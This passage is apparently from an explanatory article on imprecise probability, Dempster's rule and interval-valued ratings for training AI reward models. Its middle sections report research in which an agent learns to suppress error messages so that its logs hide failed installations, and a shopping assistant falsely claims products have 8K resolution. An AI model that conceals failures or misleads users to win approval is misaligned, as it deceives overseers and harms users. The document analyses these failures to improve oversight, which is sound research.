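The shortcut is not exact for every credal set. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) proves that the Choquet integral never exceeds the true minimum. The two are equal if the lower probabilities are "2-monotone" and the credal set contains every distribution that gives each event at least its lower probability. Lower probabilities are 2-monotone if, for any events A and B, the lower probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B" add up to at least the sum of the lower probabilities of A and B. The credal set of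 a mass function meets both conditions.

Halpern and Pucella give an example of a set that leaves out some of these distributions. Three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the set contains three distributions. The first gives probability 3/8 to the outcome worth 2 and 5/8 to the one worth 3. The second gives 3/8 to the outcome worth 3 and 5/8 to the one worth 1. The third gives 3/8 to the outcome worth 1 and 5/8 to the one worth 2, and has the smallest expected utility, 1.625. Adding a fourth distribution that swaps the third one's two probabilities lowers the smallest expected utility to 1.375 but doesn't change the lower probability of any event. The Choquet integral depends only on the lower probabilities, so it is 1.375 for both sets. A developer who builds a credal set in some other way, such as by collecting several models' predictions, may therefore get bounds that are too cautious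 if they keep only the lower probabilities.

### Lower previsions

The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory that covers all of these cases. Its basic object is the lower prevision, which Wheeler explains through prices in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*. Suppose a ticket pays, in euros, the score that an answer turns out to deserve. Someone with precise beliefs would buy or sell the ticket at the same price. Someone less sure might buy it for up to 4.60 euros and sell it for no less than 8.40. These prices are the ticket's lower and upper previsions, and the person doesn't have to trade at any price between them.

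Lower previsions are coherent if they obey three rules. A ticket's lower prevision is at least its smallest possible payoff. Multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the lower prevision by the same number. The lower prevision of two tickets together is at least the sum of their separate lower previsions.

Wheeler uses a soup can that may land upright, upside down or on its side to show that bounds on the probabilities of events are not enough to determine an upper prevision. Two different credal sets give the can a 25% to 60% chance of landing on its side and a 15% to 50% chance of each of the other two outcomes. A ticket that pays 1 euro if the can lands on its side and costs 1 euro if it lands upside down has an upper prevision of 0.45 under one credal set and 0.35 under the other.

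The difference matters when raters make comparisons. Suppose the kettle rater adds that a shop is at least as likely to refuse an expired guarantee as to mend the kettle free of charge. If the guarantee has expired, the highest expected value of sending the kettle back is then 6, reached when these two outcomes have a probability of one half each. Bounds on individual events would record only that a free repair is at most 50% likely, so they would still allow an even split between a free and a paid repair, which is worth 6.5 but contradicts the rater's comparison. Mass functions are enough when the evidence consists of sets with known weights, but a form that also collects comparisons needs the more general theory.

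### Why lower expectations don't simply add up

Walley's third rule is known as superadditivity:

$$\underline{E}(X+Y)\;\geq\;\underline{E}(X)+\underline{E}(Y)$$

The lower expectation of a sum can be much larger than the sum of the lower expectations, as in an example by Daniel Ellsberg that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to motivate imprecise probabilities. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The mass function puts 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the set of blue and yellow. A ticket that pays 1 if the drawn marble is blue has a lower expectation of 0, because the urn may contain no blue marbles. A ticket for yellow also has a lower expectation of 0, for the same reason. But the two tickets together have a lower expectation of 2/3, because one of them pays whenever the marble is not red.

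Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, yet prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution can explain both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. Lower expectations can explain both, because they are 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

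A developer can run into superadditivity when adding scores for separate criteria. Suppose sending the kettle back gets 4 for cost and 1 for speed if the shop repairs it free over three weeks, and 1 for cost and 4 for speed if the shop refuses at once. The total is 5 either way. But adding the two lower expectations gives 2 and adding the two upper expectations gives 8, so the total appears highly uncertain. The developer can avoid this by adding the scores within each outcome before taking the minimum and maximum. The same problem arises when rewards accumulate over many steps.

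Halpern and Pucella note an exception for belief functions, where the lower expectation of a sum equals the sum of the lower expectations if the two quantities never move in opposite directions. If an outcome with a better cost score than another never has a worse speed score, the developer can calculate the two lower expectations separately and add them.

Superadditivity also matters when people share an uncertain gain. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) studies groups that agree how to divide their earnings before they know the state. Each member values their share by its Choquet integral. If all members hold the same belief function, the values of their shares cannot add up to more than the value of the total. When members hold different belief functions, which the paper also allows, it gives no exact test of whether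 an agreement is stable against some members leaving to form their own group.

### Averaging a panel's ranges

In the headphones example, the masses came from probabilities of states, but they can also come from a panel of raters. Suppose ten raters score one answer, and five say "6 to 8", three say "2 to 8" and two say "4 to 5". If every rater has equal weight, the three ranges have masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The lower expectation is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.4, and the upper expectation is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4.

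The meaning of these numbers depends on what the raters disagree about. If each rater has a personal score and knows it only within a range, the average of the ten personal scores must lie between 4.4 and 7.4. If the answer has one correct score, "6 to 8" and "4 to 5" can't both be right. Each mass must then represent the probability that its report is the one to trust, and the share of raters who gave that report is a crude estimate of this probability.

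If an eleventh rater answers "0 to 10", averaging widens the result to between 4.0 and 7.6. This makes sense if the new rater's own score counts towards the average, since that score could be anything. But if everyone is estimating the same correct score, a rater who knows nothing should not weaken the evidence from the other ten.

When the raters are estimating one correct score and none makes mistakes, the developer should keep only the scores that all their ranges share, which is the intersection of the ranges. For the first eight raters, the intersection is "6 to 8", and the "0 to 10" rater has no effect. With all ten original raters, no score is left. Intersection uses more of the information in the ranges than averaging does, but a single mistaken rater can make it fail.

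### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule of combination is a form of intersection that allows for mistakes, starting by giving each report a degree of reliability. Thierry, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of the qualification and behavior of a contributor*, use the example of someone who is 70% certain that a photo shows a crow or a raven rather than an eagle, but can't tell which of the two it is. The set of crow and raven gets a mass of 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 goes to the full set of three birds, which represents ignorance. Similarly, a rating of "6 to 8" that is 80% reliable puts a mass of 0.8 on that range and 0.2 on the whole scale.

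The rule then multiplies the masses of every pair of sets from the two sources and gives each product to the intersection of the pair. If two sets have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and rescales the other masses so that they add up to 1:

$$(m_1\oplus m_2)(A)=\frac{1}{1-k}\sum_{B\cap C=A}m_1(B)\,m_2(C),\qquad k=\sum_{B\cap C=\emptyset}m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

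For example, suppose a report of "6 to 8" is 80% reliable and a report of "4 to 5" is 50% reliable. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The remaining products are 0.4 for "6 to 8", 0.1 for "4 to 5" and 0.1 for the whole scale. Dividing each by their sum, 0.6, gives masses of about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the expectation lies between 4.7 and 7.8.

Applied to the full panel, the methods give very different results.

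| Method | Result for the ten raters |
|---|---|
| Average the masses | 4.4 to 7.4 |
| Keep every score that at least one rater allows | 2 to 8 |
| Keep only scores that all raters allow | No score left |
| Dempster's rule, all reports certain | Undefined |
| Dempster's rule, each report 80% reliable | 6.0 to 8.0 |

The last result puts more than 99% of the mass on "6 to 8" because the rule treats the reports as independent. Under that assumption, the chance that all five "6 to 8" raters are unreliable is only 0.03%, while the chance that both "4 to 5" raters are unreliable is 4%, and at least one of the two groups must be wrong. But raters who judge the same advice without knowing the date of purchase may share the same mistaken assumption about how old kettles usually are. If they do, their five reports are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Thierry and colleagues state that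 the sources must be reliable, distinct and cognitively independent.

For large crowds, they describe the LNS rule as an alternative, which requires only that most sources be reliable. It groups the reports that support the same set and reduces a group's weight more when it makes up a smaller share of all reports, so a small group has less influence even if its members are very certain.

Thierry and colleagues developed MONITOR, which estimates each person's reliability from their qualification for the task and their behaviour, then discounts their answers accordingly. It doesn't need test questions with known answers. In experiments with real crowd workers, who could select several answers when unsure, it identified the correct answer more often than majority voting. Thierry and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people are more certain of their answers when allowed to give imprecise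 ones. These results concern questions with one correct answer, and are weaker evidence about ratings of quality.

A person may also give more than one range. *Real bird dataset with imprecise and uncertain values* (2022) describes six rounds of photo labelling, four of which allowed imprecise answers. In two of those, the researchers asked people to narrow or widen their first answer, which produces nested sets. A rater might say "probably 6 to 7, and surely 4 to 8". If "probably" means 70%, the range 6 to 7 gets a mass of 0.7 and the range 4 to 8 gets 0.3, so the expectation lies between 5.4 and 7.3.

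### Conflicting evidence

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is an example by Lotfi Zadeh. Suppose two raters classify a comment as an insult, a joke or an advertisement. The first gives 0.9 to "insult", the second gives 0.9 to "joke", and both give 0.1 to "advertisement". They overlap only on "advertisement", with a product of 0.01. The rule discards the other 0.99 as conflict and assigns "advertisement" a probability of 1, although both raters thought it unlikely.

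*Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares this result with those of other rules. Yager's rule moves the conflicting 0.99 to the full set, which leaves near-total ignorance. Dubois and Prade's rule assigns each conflicting product to the pair of labels involved, which puts 0.81 on "insult or joke". *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) surveys many such rules and their use with interval data.

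Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that people should check the conflict between sources and the sources' reliability before applying it. If each rater is only 90% reliable, the mass on "advertisement" falls from 100% to about 13%, and "insult" and "joke" get about 41% each. The original result assumed that neither rater could be wrong, which left "advertisement" as the only possible label.

*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that there is no theory for deciding in advance when conflict is too high to trust the result, and that two equally reliable sources can still conflict. This is a fair criticism of applying the rule automatically. Developers can estimate a rater's reliability from past answers, but the rule's result is still sensitive to that estimate when raters disagree strongly.

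In another defence, Haenni lets the labels overlap. *DSmT* replies that this changes the problem, because Zadeh's possibilities were mutually exclusive. But overlapping labels would suit many rating tasks better, since a comment can be both a joke and an insult.

Combining evidence with Dempster's rule can give narrower bounds than updating every distribution in the credal set. Suppose someone draws a marble from Ellsberg's urn, where one third of the marbles are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, and a reliable witness says it isn't yellow. Dempster's rule moves the mass on "blue or yellow" to blue, so the probability of red is exactly 1/3. Updating every distribution instead gives red a probability anywhere from 1/3 to 1, because the urn may contain no blue marbles. Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer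 Belief Functions*, accept that the two approaches are incompatible and build a decision theory for use with Dempster's rule. Its utility intervals always lie within the lower and upper expectations. A developer who needs bounds that hold for every allowed distribution should not combine the evidence with Dempster's rule before computing them.

### Statements about norms

Sets also help interpret what people say about social norms. Suppose an assistant is learning whether a company's staff must copy their manager into emails to customers. Copying could be required, optional or forbidden. An employee who says "you don't have to" rules out only "required", so the mass goes to the set "optional or forbidden". If this statement is 80% reliable and a colleague's "always do it" is 40% reliable, the conflict is 0.32. After rescaling, Dempster's rule puts 0.71 on "optional or forbidden", 0.12 on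 "required" and 0.18 on the full set. The belief that copying isn't required is 0.71 and its plausibility is 0.88, but the belief that copying is optional is still 0 because nobody has said that staff may do it.

If the first employee repeats the statement and the assistant counts it as new evidence, the belief that copying isn't required rises to 0.94, although the assistant has learned nothing new. The assistant therefore has to record which statements it has already used. Its conclusion is also only about what the staff believe the norm is, and they could all agree on a bad norm.

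### Disagreement about values

Disagreement and ignorance produce different lower and upper expectations, provided that the developer records them differently. If half the raters give an answer a score of exactly 2 and the other half give it exactly 8, each score has a mass of 0.5, and the lower and upper expectations are both 5. If every rater says "2 or 8, depending on a fact I don't have", all the mass is on the set {2, 8}, so the lower expectation is 2 and the upper is 8. If the developer recorded the first panel's ratings as the range "2 to 8", they would lose the information about how the raters were divided.

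Disagreement about values can still be treated as uncertainty when a fact determines which values apply. For example, an assistant may not know which group of raters shares its user's values. If the raters are a random sample of the people the user might be, the user's expected score is 5. If nobody knows how common each group is among users, the expected score could be anywhere from 2 to 8, and the assistant can narrow this range by asking the user.

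When a single policy has to serve everyone, there may be no fact about whose values are correct, and a score of 5 is then just the panel's average. Using that average gives every rater equal weight and assumes that one point means as much on one person's scale as on another's. Both are ethical choices that the developer has to defend separately. The lower expectation is also 5, so it doesn't protect the dissatisfied half either.

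People who believe that ethical questions have correct answers might treat raters as fallible witnesses to those answers. Dempster's rule would then apply in principle, but it needs a reliability for each rater. For bird photos, a developer can check an estimate of reliability by comparing the rater's labels with the correct species, but there is no agreed answer key for values.

Raters on a panel often disagree about both facts and values. The developer can test this by giving all the raters the missing fact and asking them to rate again. If the two who said "4 to 5" still say so after seeing the receipt, the missing date was not the reason for their low scores.

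## Raters who see only part of what happened

The rater in the kettle example lacked a fact about the user, but people who rate AI agents often lack facts about what the agent did. An agent may run hundreds of commands or read dozens of web pages, while the rater sees only a summary, a log or a final answer that several different courses of action could have produced. This is probably the most common reason a rater faces a set of possible outcomes. This kind of gap is also more dangerous than a missing receipt, because the agent's own actions affect what the rater sees, and training can reward the agent for hiding things.

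### A log that fits two histories

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem using the example of an agent that installs software and a rater who sees only the log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for computing. It can install CUDA normally, so that the log records success or failure, or it can add a command that suppresses error messages.

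| After installing the drivers, the agent | The log shows about CUDA | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Nothing | 1 |
| Tries normally and fails | An error | −4 |
| Tries with errors suppressed and fails | Nothing | −5 |
| Succeeds, with or without suppression | A success message | 11 |

The return is the total reward for a complete history, which is everything that happened from start to finish. A hidden failure has a lower return than an open one because people dislike concealment. In the paper, the penalty for concealment can be any size, and the figures here use one point.

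The rater turns each observation into a belief, which assigns a probability to every history that could have produced it. The belief matrix $\mathbf{B}$ collects these probabilities, with one row for each observation and one column for each history. If $G$ lists the returns of all histories, the rater's expected return for an observation $o$ is

$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o)=\sum_{h}B(h\mid o)\,G(h)$$

A rater who thinks a blank log is equally likely to mean "stopped" or "failed and hid it" assigns it an expected return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. When comparing two logs, the rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logs' expected returns as the scores.

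Ordinary RLHF ignores the difference between a log and the history behind it, so it favours the policy whose logs look best on average. Suppose a CUDA installation succeeds half the time. Attempting it without suppressing errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average. Suppressing errors is worth only 3 but appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, so training teaches the agent to suppress them. The incentive disappears only if the rater is more than five sixths sure that a blank log conceals a failure.

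### Looking better and proving innocence

A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. Stopping after the drivers is then the best policy, with a return of 1, while attempting the installation normally has a return of −2.5. But if the rater is 90% sure that a blank log conceals a failure, stopping appears to the rater to be worth −4.4. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because an error message shows the rater that the agent hid nothing.

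Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if the rater overestimates its returns by more, on average, than those of a reference policy, and it also appears to earn more than the reference policy. They call the second failure overjustification. A policy shows it if the rater underestimates its returns by less than those of the reference policy, but its true return is lower. Their everyday example of this is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

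They prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any policy ordinary RLHF selects that isn't truly optimal shows at least one of these two failures relative to any optimal policy RLHF would not have selected. The definitions of the failures refer only to returns and the rater's errors, so an agent can meet them without intending to deceive anyone. The result also extends to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

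The gap between apparent and true returns would close if the rater knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. A rater who knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA with errors suppressed would score every blank log −5. In practice, raters judge an agent whose policy changes during training.

### Differences that feedback cannot recover

A developer who knows the belief matrix can try to work backwards from the rater's choices to the true returns. Whether this succeeds depends on a second matrix, $\mathbf{\Gamma}$, which turns rewards into returns by adding up the rewards for the situations that each history passes through. Its image, $\operatorname{im}\mathbf{\Gamma}$, contains every list of returns that some reward function could produce. The kernel of the belief matrix, $\ker\mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero for every observation.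 Even with unlimited comparisons, the developer can't distinguish the true returns $G$ from any other returns of the form

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf{B}\cap\operatorname{im}\mathbf{\Gamma}$$

The constant $c$ doesn't affect which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every return. But a change $G'$ that lies in both the kernel and the image can affect which policy is best without affecting any of the rater's choices. If $G'=0$ is the only such change, the choices determine the returns up to the constant.

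In the CUDA example, a success message looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, which leaves a dangerous ambiguity. If the rater considers the two kinds of success equally likely, the feedback determines only their average return, which is 11. Both could be worth 11, or a normal success could be worth 1 and a success with errors suppressed 21. A reward model with the second pair of values predicts every comparison correctly, yet it assigns a value of −1.5 to trying normally and 8 to suppressing errors. With a 50% chance of success, the agent will learn to suppress errors as soon as the model assigns a success with errors suppressed more than one point above a normal one.

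The ambiguity disappears in the paper's other example, in which an agent installs Python and may then add the NumPy package. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as stopping after Python. Every other history produces its own log, so the feedback determines its return. Doing nothing is worth 0, trying NumPy without Python fails and is worth −1, and installing Python but failing with NumPy is worth 0. Adding the situations in the first and third histories and subtracting those in the second leaves exactly the situations in "install Python and stop", which must therefore be worth 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1. If the rater gives the ambiguous log 3.5 and thinks its two explanations are equally likely, the successful NumPy installation must be worth 6.

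This calculation requires the rater's actual belief. If the developer wrongly assumes that the rater thinks a quiet success is only 40% likely, the result is 7.25. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

They also simulated each example in two settings. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while a learner that knew the belief matrix found it in three. That learner failed in one CUDA setting, where it still learned to hide errors. They attribute its success in the other CUDA setting to luck, because some ambiguity remained there too.

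When the feedback fits more than one reward function, the developer can keep them all instead of picking one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these reward functions the feasible set and optimise for the worst one in it. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses this approach to decide which of two policies is better. In the CUDA example, the developer would have to limit the set first, because the rater's choices are consistent with one kind of success being worth a thousand points more than the other.

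### Modelling what raters believe

Nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a complex task, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* replaces histories with features, which are general properties that people care about. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters who watched a video sometimes thought it had done so when it was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is still correct information about grasping, and the developer can attribute it to that feature instead of to what the hand actually did.

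In this model, each feature has a weight, and the true return is the sum of each feature's weight multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. The rater uses the same weights but multiplies them by how strongly each feature *seems* to be present. The developer can recover the returns if the observations lead the rater to believe in enough different combinations of features. Suppose a rater cares about grasping the ball and about not damaging it. If some videos seem to show a clean grasp and others a grasp with damage, the developer can work out the weight of damage from the difference in scores. If the rater never notices damage, the developer can't work out its weight from any number of ratings.

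Developers don't have a list of a rater's features either. The paper proposes using a model that "covers" the true belief model, meaning it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. A model covers the true one if a linear map takes its features to the rater's and agrees with the rater's beliefs about the observations. A covering model can replace the true one if its features leave no ambiguity. Richer models are more likely to cover the rater's beliefs, but they have more weights for the feedback to determine. The paper suggests building covering models from the internal representations of large pretrained models. The work is theoretical, and whether those representations can be mapped to a rater's features is an empirical question.

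Raters also have beliefs about what the agent will be able to do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an agent that learns to prefer it and then drives imperfectly may go over the edge. In the paper's human study, priming people with different ideas about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The paper also bounds the loss in the trained policy's return by the gap between the rater's beliefs and the ideal ones. Telling raters how capable the agent is may therefore be an easy way to improve the feedback.

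Sometimes the learning system, like the raters, has to work out what happened from incomplete records. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a learner that first estimates how the environment works, then uses this model to update its probabilities for the hidden state after each observation, and finally fits a reward function to people's comparisons. Small errors in the model can accumulate over a long history.

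Their bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. The first, sampling error, shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so collecting four times as many halves it. The other two come from the learner's mistaken beliefs and from a correction that keeps the estimate stable, and more comparisons do not directly reduce either. With a belief error of $\epsilon$, the sampling error falls to the size of the other two after roughly $1/\epsilon$ comparisons, up to problem-dependent factors. Beyond that point, a developer gains more from improving the model of the environment than from collecting more comparisons.

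The guarantee requires the effect of past states to fade quickly enough. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that this condition can be too conservative when events are nearly deterministic, as they often are on a computer. The guarantee also assumes that people's preferences follow from the correct probabilities and that only the learner's probabilities are inexact, but the rater in the CUDA example may believe anything.

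### Showing raters what happened next

The developer can also show raters more. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a rater who has just read some advice must predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user does next and what results, then shows the rater this simulated outcome before asking for feedback. The simulator may be wrong, but as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant said, the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

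They trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products. Customers had to ask the assistant about these features. A larger language model played the customers and raters during training. When assistants were trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but the real benefit to customers fell. In one conversation, an assistant trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the models had 8K resolution, although none did. The assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

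Two hundred people then tried the finished assistants. Real benefit was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
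| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why ordinary feedback misses the problem: people liked the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. The test favoured hindsight, however, because a single fact determined whether a purchase was suitable. Liang and colleagues expect tasks with many stages to need simulations that adapt to the situation.

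A simulated outcome is also only one possible outcome, sampled according to the simulator's probabilities. A developer who wants bounds could show the rater several simulated outcomes and record the lowest and highest scores, although the simulator may never produce the worst case.

### Keeping every history that fits

All these methods assign one set of probabilities to what the rater could not see. The set-valued alternative keeps every history that fits the observation and does not specify their probabilities. de Cooman and Zaffalon (2014), in *Updating with incomplete observations*, develop this approach for cases in which nobody knows why an observation is incomplete. In the longer version, *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, they describe a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects it perfectly. If a patient's result is missing and nobody knows how results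 go missing, the probability of illness could be anything from 0 to 1. The patient is certainly ill if the laboratory loses only positive results and certainly healthy if it loses only negative ones, so the 1% rate does not justify concluding that the patient is 99% likely to be healthy.

The usual calculation is correct if every state that could have produced the observation was equally likely to do so. An agent that suppresses error messages violates this condition, because its log is blank exactly when the installation fails. Assigning the rater a belief about hidden failures can correct for this only if the belief is right.

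The following example applies the set-valued approach to the CUDA agent, with a 50% chance of success. A blank log has a range of returns from −5 to 1, and every other log has one exact return. The lower and upper expectations weight each log by the share of runs that produce it.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return, if the rater is 50% suspicious | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
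| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −5 | 1 |
| Try normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 6 |

Suppressing errors lowers the lower expectation from 3.5 to 3 and raises the upper one from 3.5 to 6. In general, hiding a result adds histories to the set that the rater must consider, so the lowest return in the set cannot rise and the highest cannot fall, as long as hiding the result doesn't also improve it. An agent trained on the lower expectation therefore gains nothing by hiding results, which is one argument for the pessimistic methods of training language models.

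This protection is easy to lose. If the developer averages the two expectations, suppressing errors looks better than trying normally unless the lower expectation gets more than five sixths of the weight. The threshold for the rater's suspicion is the same, because both numbers set how much a possible hidden failure counts against a blank log. The protection also fails if nobody has thought of suppressed errors. A blank log then seems to mean only that the agent stopped, so it gets an exact score of 1, and suppressing errors appears to be worth 6.

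Ranges can also resolve ambiguities that single scores leave. If the rater considers both ways the agent could have succeeded and reports exactly 11 for a success message, both must be worth 11, which rules out the false solution where one is worth 1 and the other 21. For a blank log, a range of −5 to 1 doesn't show which history deserves which score, so the form should also include a question about that.

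### When the sets are too wide

The lower expectation does not prevent overjustification. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, stopping is best, but its lower expectation is still −5 because the log can't rule out a hidden failure. Trying normally has a lower expectation of −2.5, so a cautious developer would train the agent to make a pointless attempt, just as the suspicious rater did.

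If the rater sees only the word "Done", every history is possible, including a hidden failure without the drivers, which is worth −6. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails then both get a range of −6 to 11, so the lower expectation gives no reason to prefer either.

De Cooman and Zaffalon's missing test result was equally uninformative, but ignorance about how an observation arose doesn't always make it uninformative. They also apply their method to the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is hidden behind one of three doors, a contestant picks a door, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. If the contestant picked the door with the car, the host can open either of the others, and nobody knows how the host would choose. The probability that the car is behind the contestant's door is then between 0 and one half, so switching to the remaining door is never worse than staying. Learning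 more about how an observation arose can narrow such bounds but can't move the probability outside them.

For an AI agent, the developer can get such information by inspecting the complete records of some runs. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest combining easy ratings of partial observations with more laborious ratings of full ones. In the CUDA example with a 10% chance of success, each inspected run in which the agent really stopped scores 1 instead of −5. If the developer inspects a random share $q$ of the blank logs, the lower expectation of stopping rises to −5 + 6$q$. This exceeds the −2.5 for trying normally when $q$ is above about 42%.

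## Fitting a reward model to interval ratings

A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. Developers fit it to a list of items $x_i$, each with a lowest score $l_i$ and a highest score $u_i$. Most methods assume the bounds reading, in which each item has one correct score somewhere in its range. The aim is to learn a function $f$ whose predictions are close to these unobserved correct scores.

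### Losses for the range "4 to 7"

The easiest way to fit a reward model to interval ratings is to replace each range with its midpoint, so that "4 to 7" becomes 5.5, and then run ordinary regression. *Weakly Supervised Regression with Interval Targets* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares this method with training on either end of the range. If the correct score is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the midpoint is wrong by a quarter of the width on average and by half the width at most, which is 0.75 and 1.5 for "4 to 7". Either end is wrong by twice as much. But using the midpoint discards the width of the range, so "4 to 7", "1 to 10" and an exact 5.5 all become the same training target.

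The projection loss keeps the range. It is zero for any prediction inside the range, and outside it equals the distance to the nearest end:

$$\pi(f(x),l,u)=\max(0,\;l-f(x))+\max(0,\;f(x)-u)$$

A prediction of 5 therefore has a loss of 0, and a prediction of 8 has a loss of 1. Where the prediction falls within the range depends on the other ratings. Support vector regression, a standard statistical method, has long used the same shape of loss to ignore small errors, but with one tolerance for the whole dataset instead of a separate one for each rating.

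The minmax loss assumes the worst about the correct score. For a prediction of 5, the worst possibility is that the answer deserves a 7, so the loss is 2. The worst score is always the end of the range that is further from the prediction. If the prediction is below the midpoint, that end is $u$, and the distance to it is the distance to the midpoint plus half the width. The same holds for $l$ if the prediction is above the midpoint, so in both cases

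$$\max_{l\le y\le u}|f(x)-y|=\left|f(x)-\frac{l+u}{2}\right|+\frac{u-l}{2}$$

Training cannot change the half-width. Minimising the worst-case absolute error therefore gives exactly the same function as absolute-error regression on midpoints.

| Prediction for "4 to 7" | Distance from midpoint | Projection loss | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
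| 8 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |

The true error always lies between the last two columns.

With squared errors, the minmax loss is no longer equivalent to regression on midpoints, and vague ratings can gain too much influence. Suppose one rater scores an answer exactly 5 and another gives it "0 to 8". Least-squares regression on the midpoints predicts 4.5. Minimising the worst-case squared error gives 4, the midpoint of the vague rating, because moving from 4 towards 5 would add more worst-case error on the vague rating than it would remove on the exact one.

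A developer can also fit two functions, one to the lowest score in each rating and one to the highest. A flexible enough model trained with squared error predicts the average low end and the average high end for similar items. These averages are the lower and upper expectations, which are 4.4 and 7.4 for the earlier panel of ten raters. Developers have to prevent the two functions from crossing, for instance by predicting the low end and a nonnegative width.

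The choice between one reward function and two depends partly on what the ranges mean. Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, argues that a model should reproduce the ranges if they are sets of acceptable scores, but should try to infer the correct score if they are bounds on it. Even with bounds, two functions are useful when the developer wants a lowest and a highest estimate for training a cautious policy.

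### What similar answers add

Ratings of similar answers can narrow each other's ranges. Pukdee, Ke and Gupta (2025), in *Learning from Interval Targets*, formalise this with a smoothness constraint. A function is $m$-Lipschitz if its values for two items never differ by more than $m$ times the distance between them. The range of any item $x'$ then limits the score of every other item $x$:

$$l_{x'}-m\|x-x'\|\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\; u_{x'}+m\|x-x'\|$$

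Suppose two kettle replies are so similar that their scores can differ by at most 1 point. A rater gives the first "4 to 7" and the second "6 to 9". Since the second scores at least 6, the first must score at least 5, and since the first scores at most 7, the second can score at most 8. The ranges shrink to "5 to 7" and "6 to 8".

This means the minmax method no longer has to consider scores that no smooth function could produce. For the first reply, the safest prediction moves from 5.5 to 6, and its worst-case error falls from 1.5 to 1. If two replies reword the same advice and must have the same score, ratings of "0 to 6" and "5 to 7" leave only scores from 5 to 6. Regression on the midpoints, 3 and 6, can predict 4.5 for both, which the second rating rules out. Pukdee and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the unconstrained method can do worse by any amount if the ranges can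 be wide enough.

The constrained worst case has no simple formula, but there are two ways to approximate it. One is to train two networks against each other. The second network is trained to produce scores that maximize the first's error, with a penalty for scores outside the ranges. The other way is to train several networks with the projection loss, then fit a final network to their predictions by minimizing either its largest or its average disagreement with them.

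Smoothness is a less natural assumption for text than for physical measurements. Adding the word "not" barely changes the wording of a reply but can turn good advice into bad, so the distance between answers has to reflect their meaning.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

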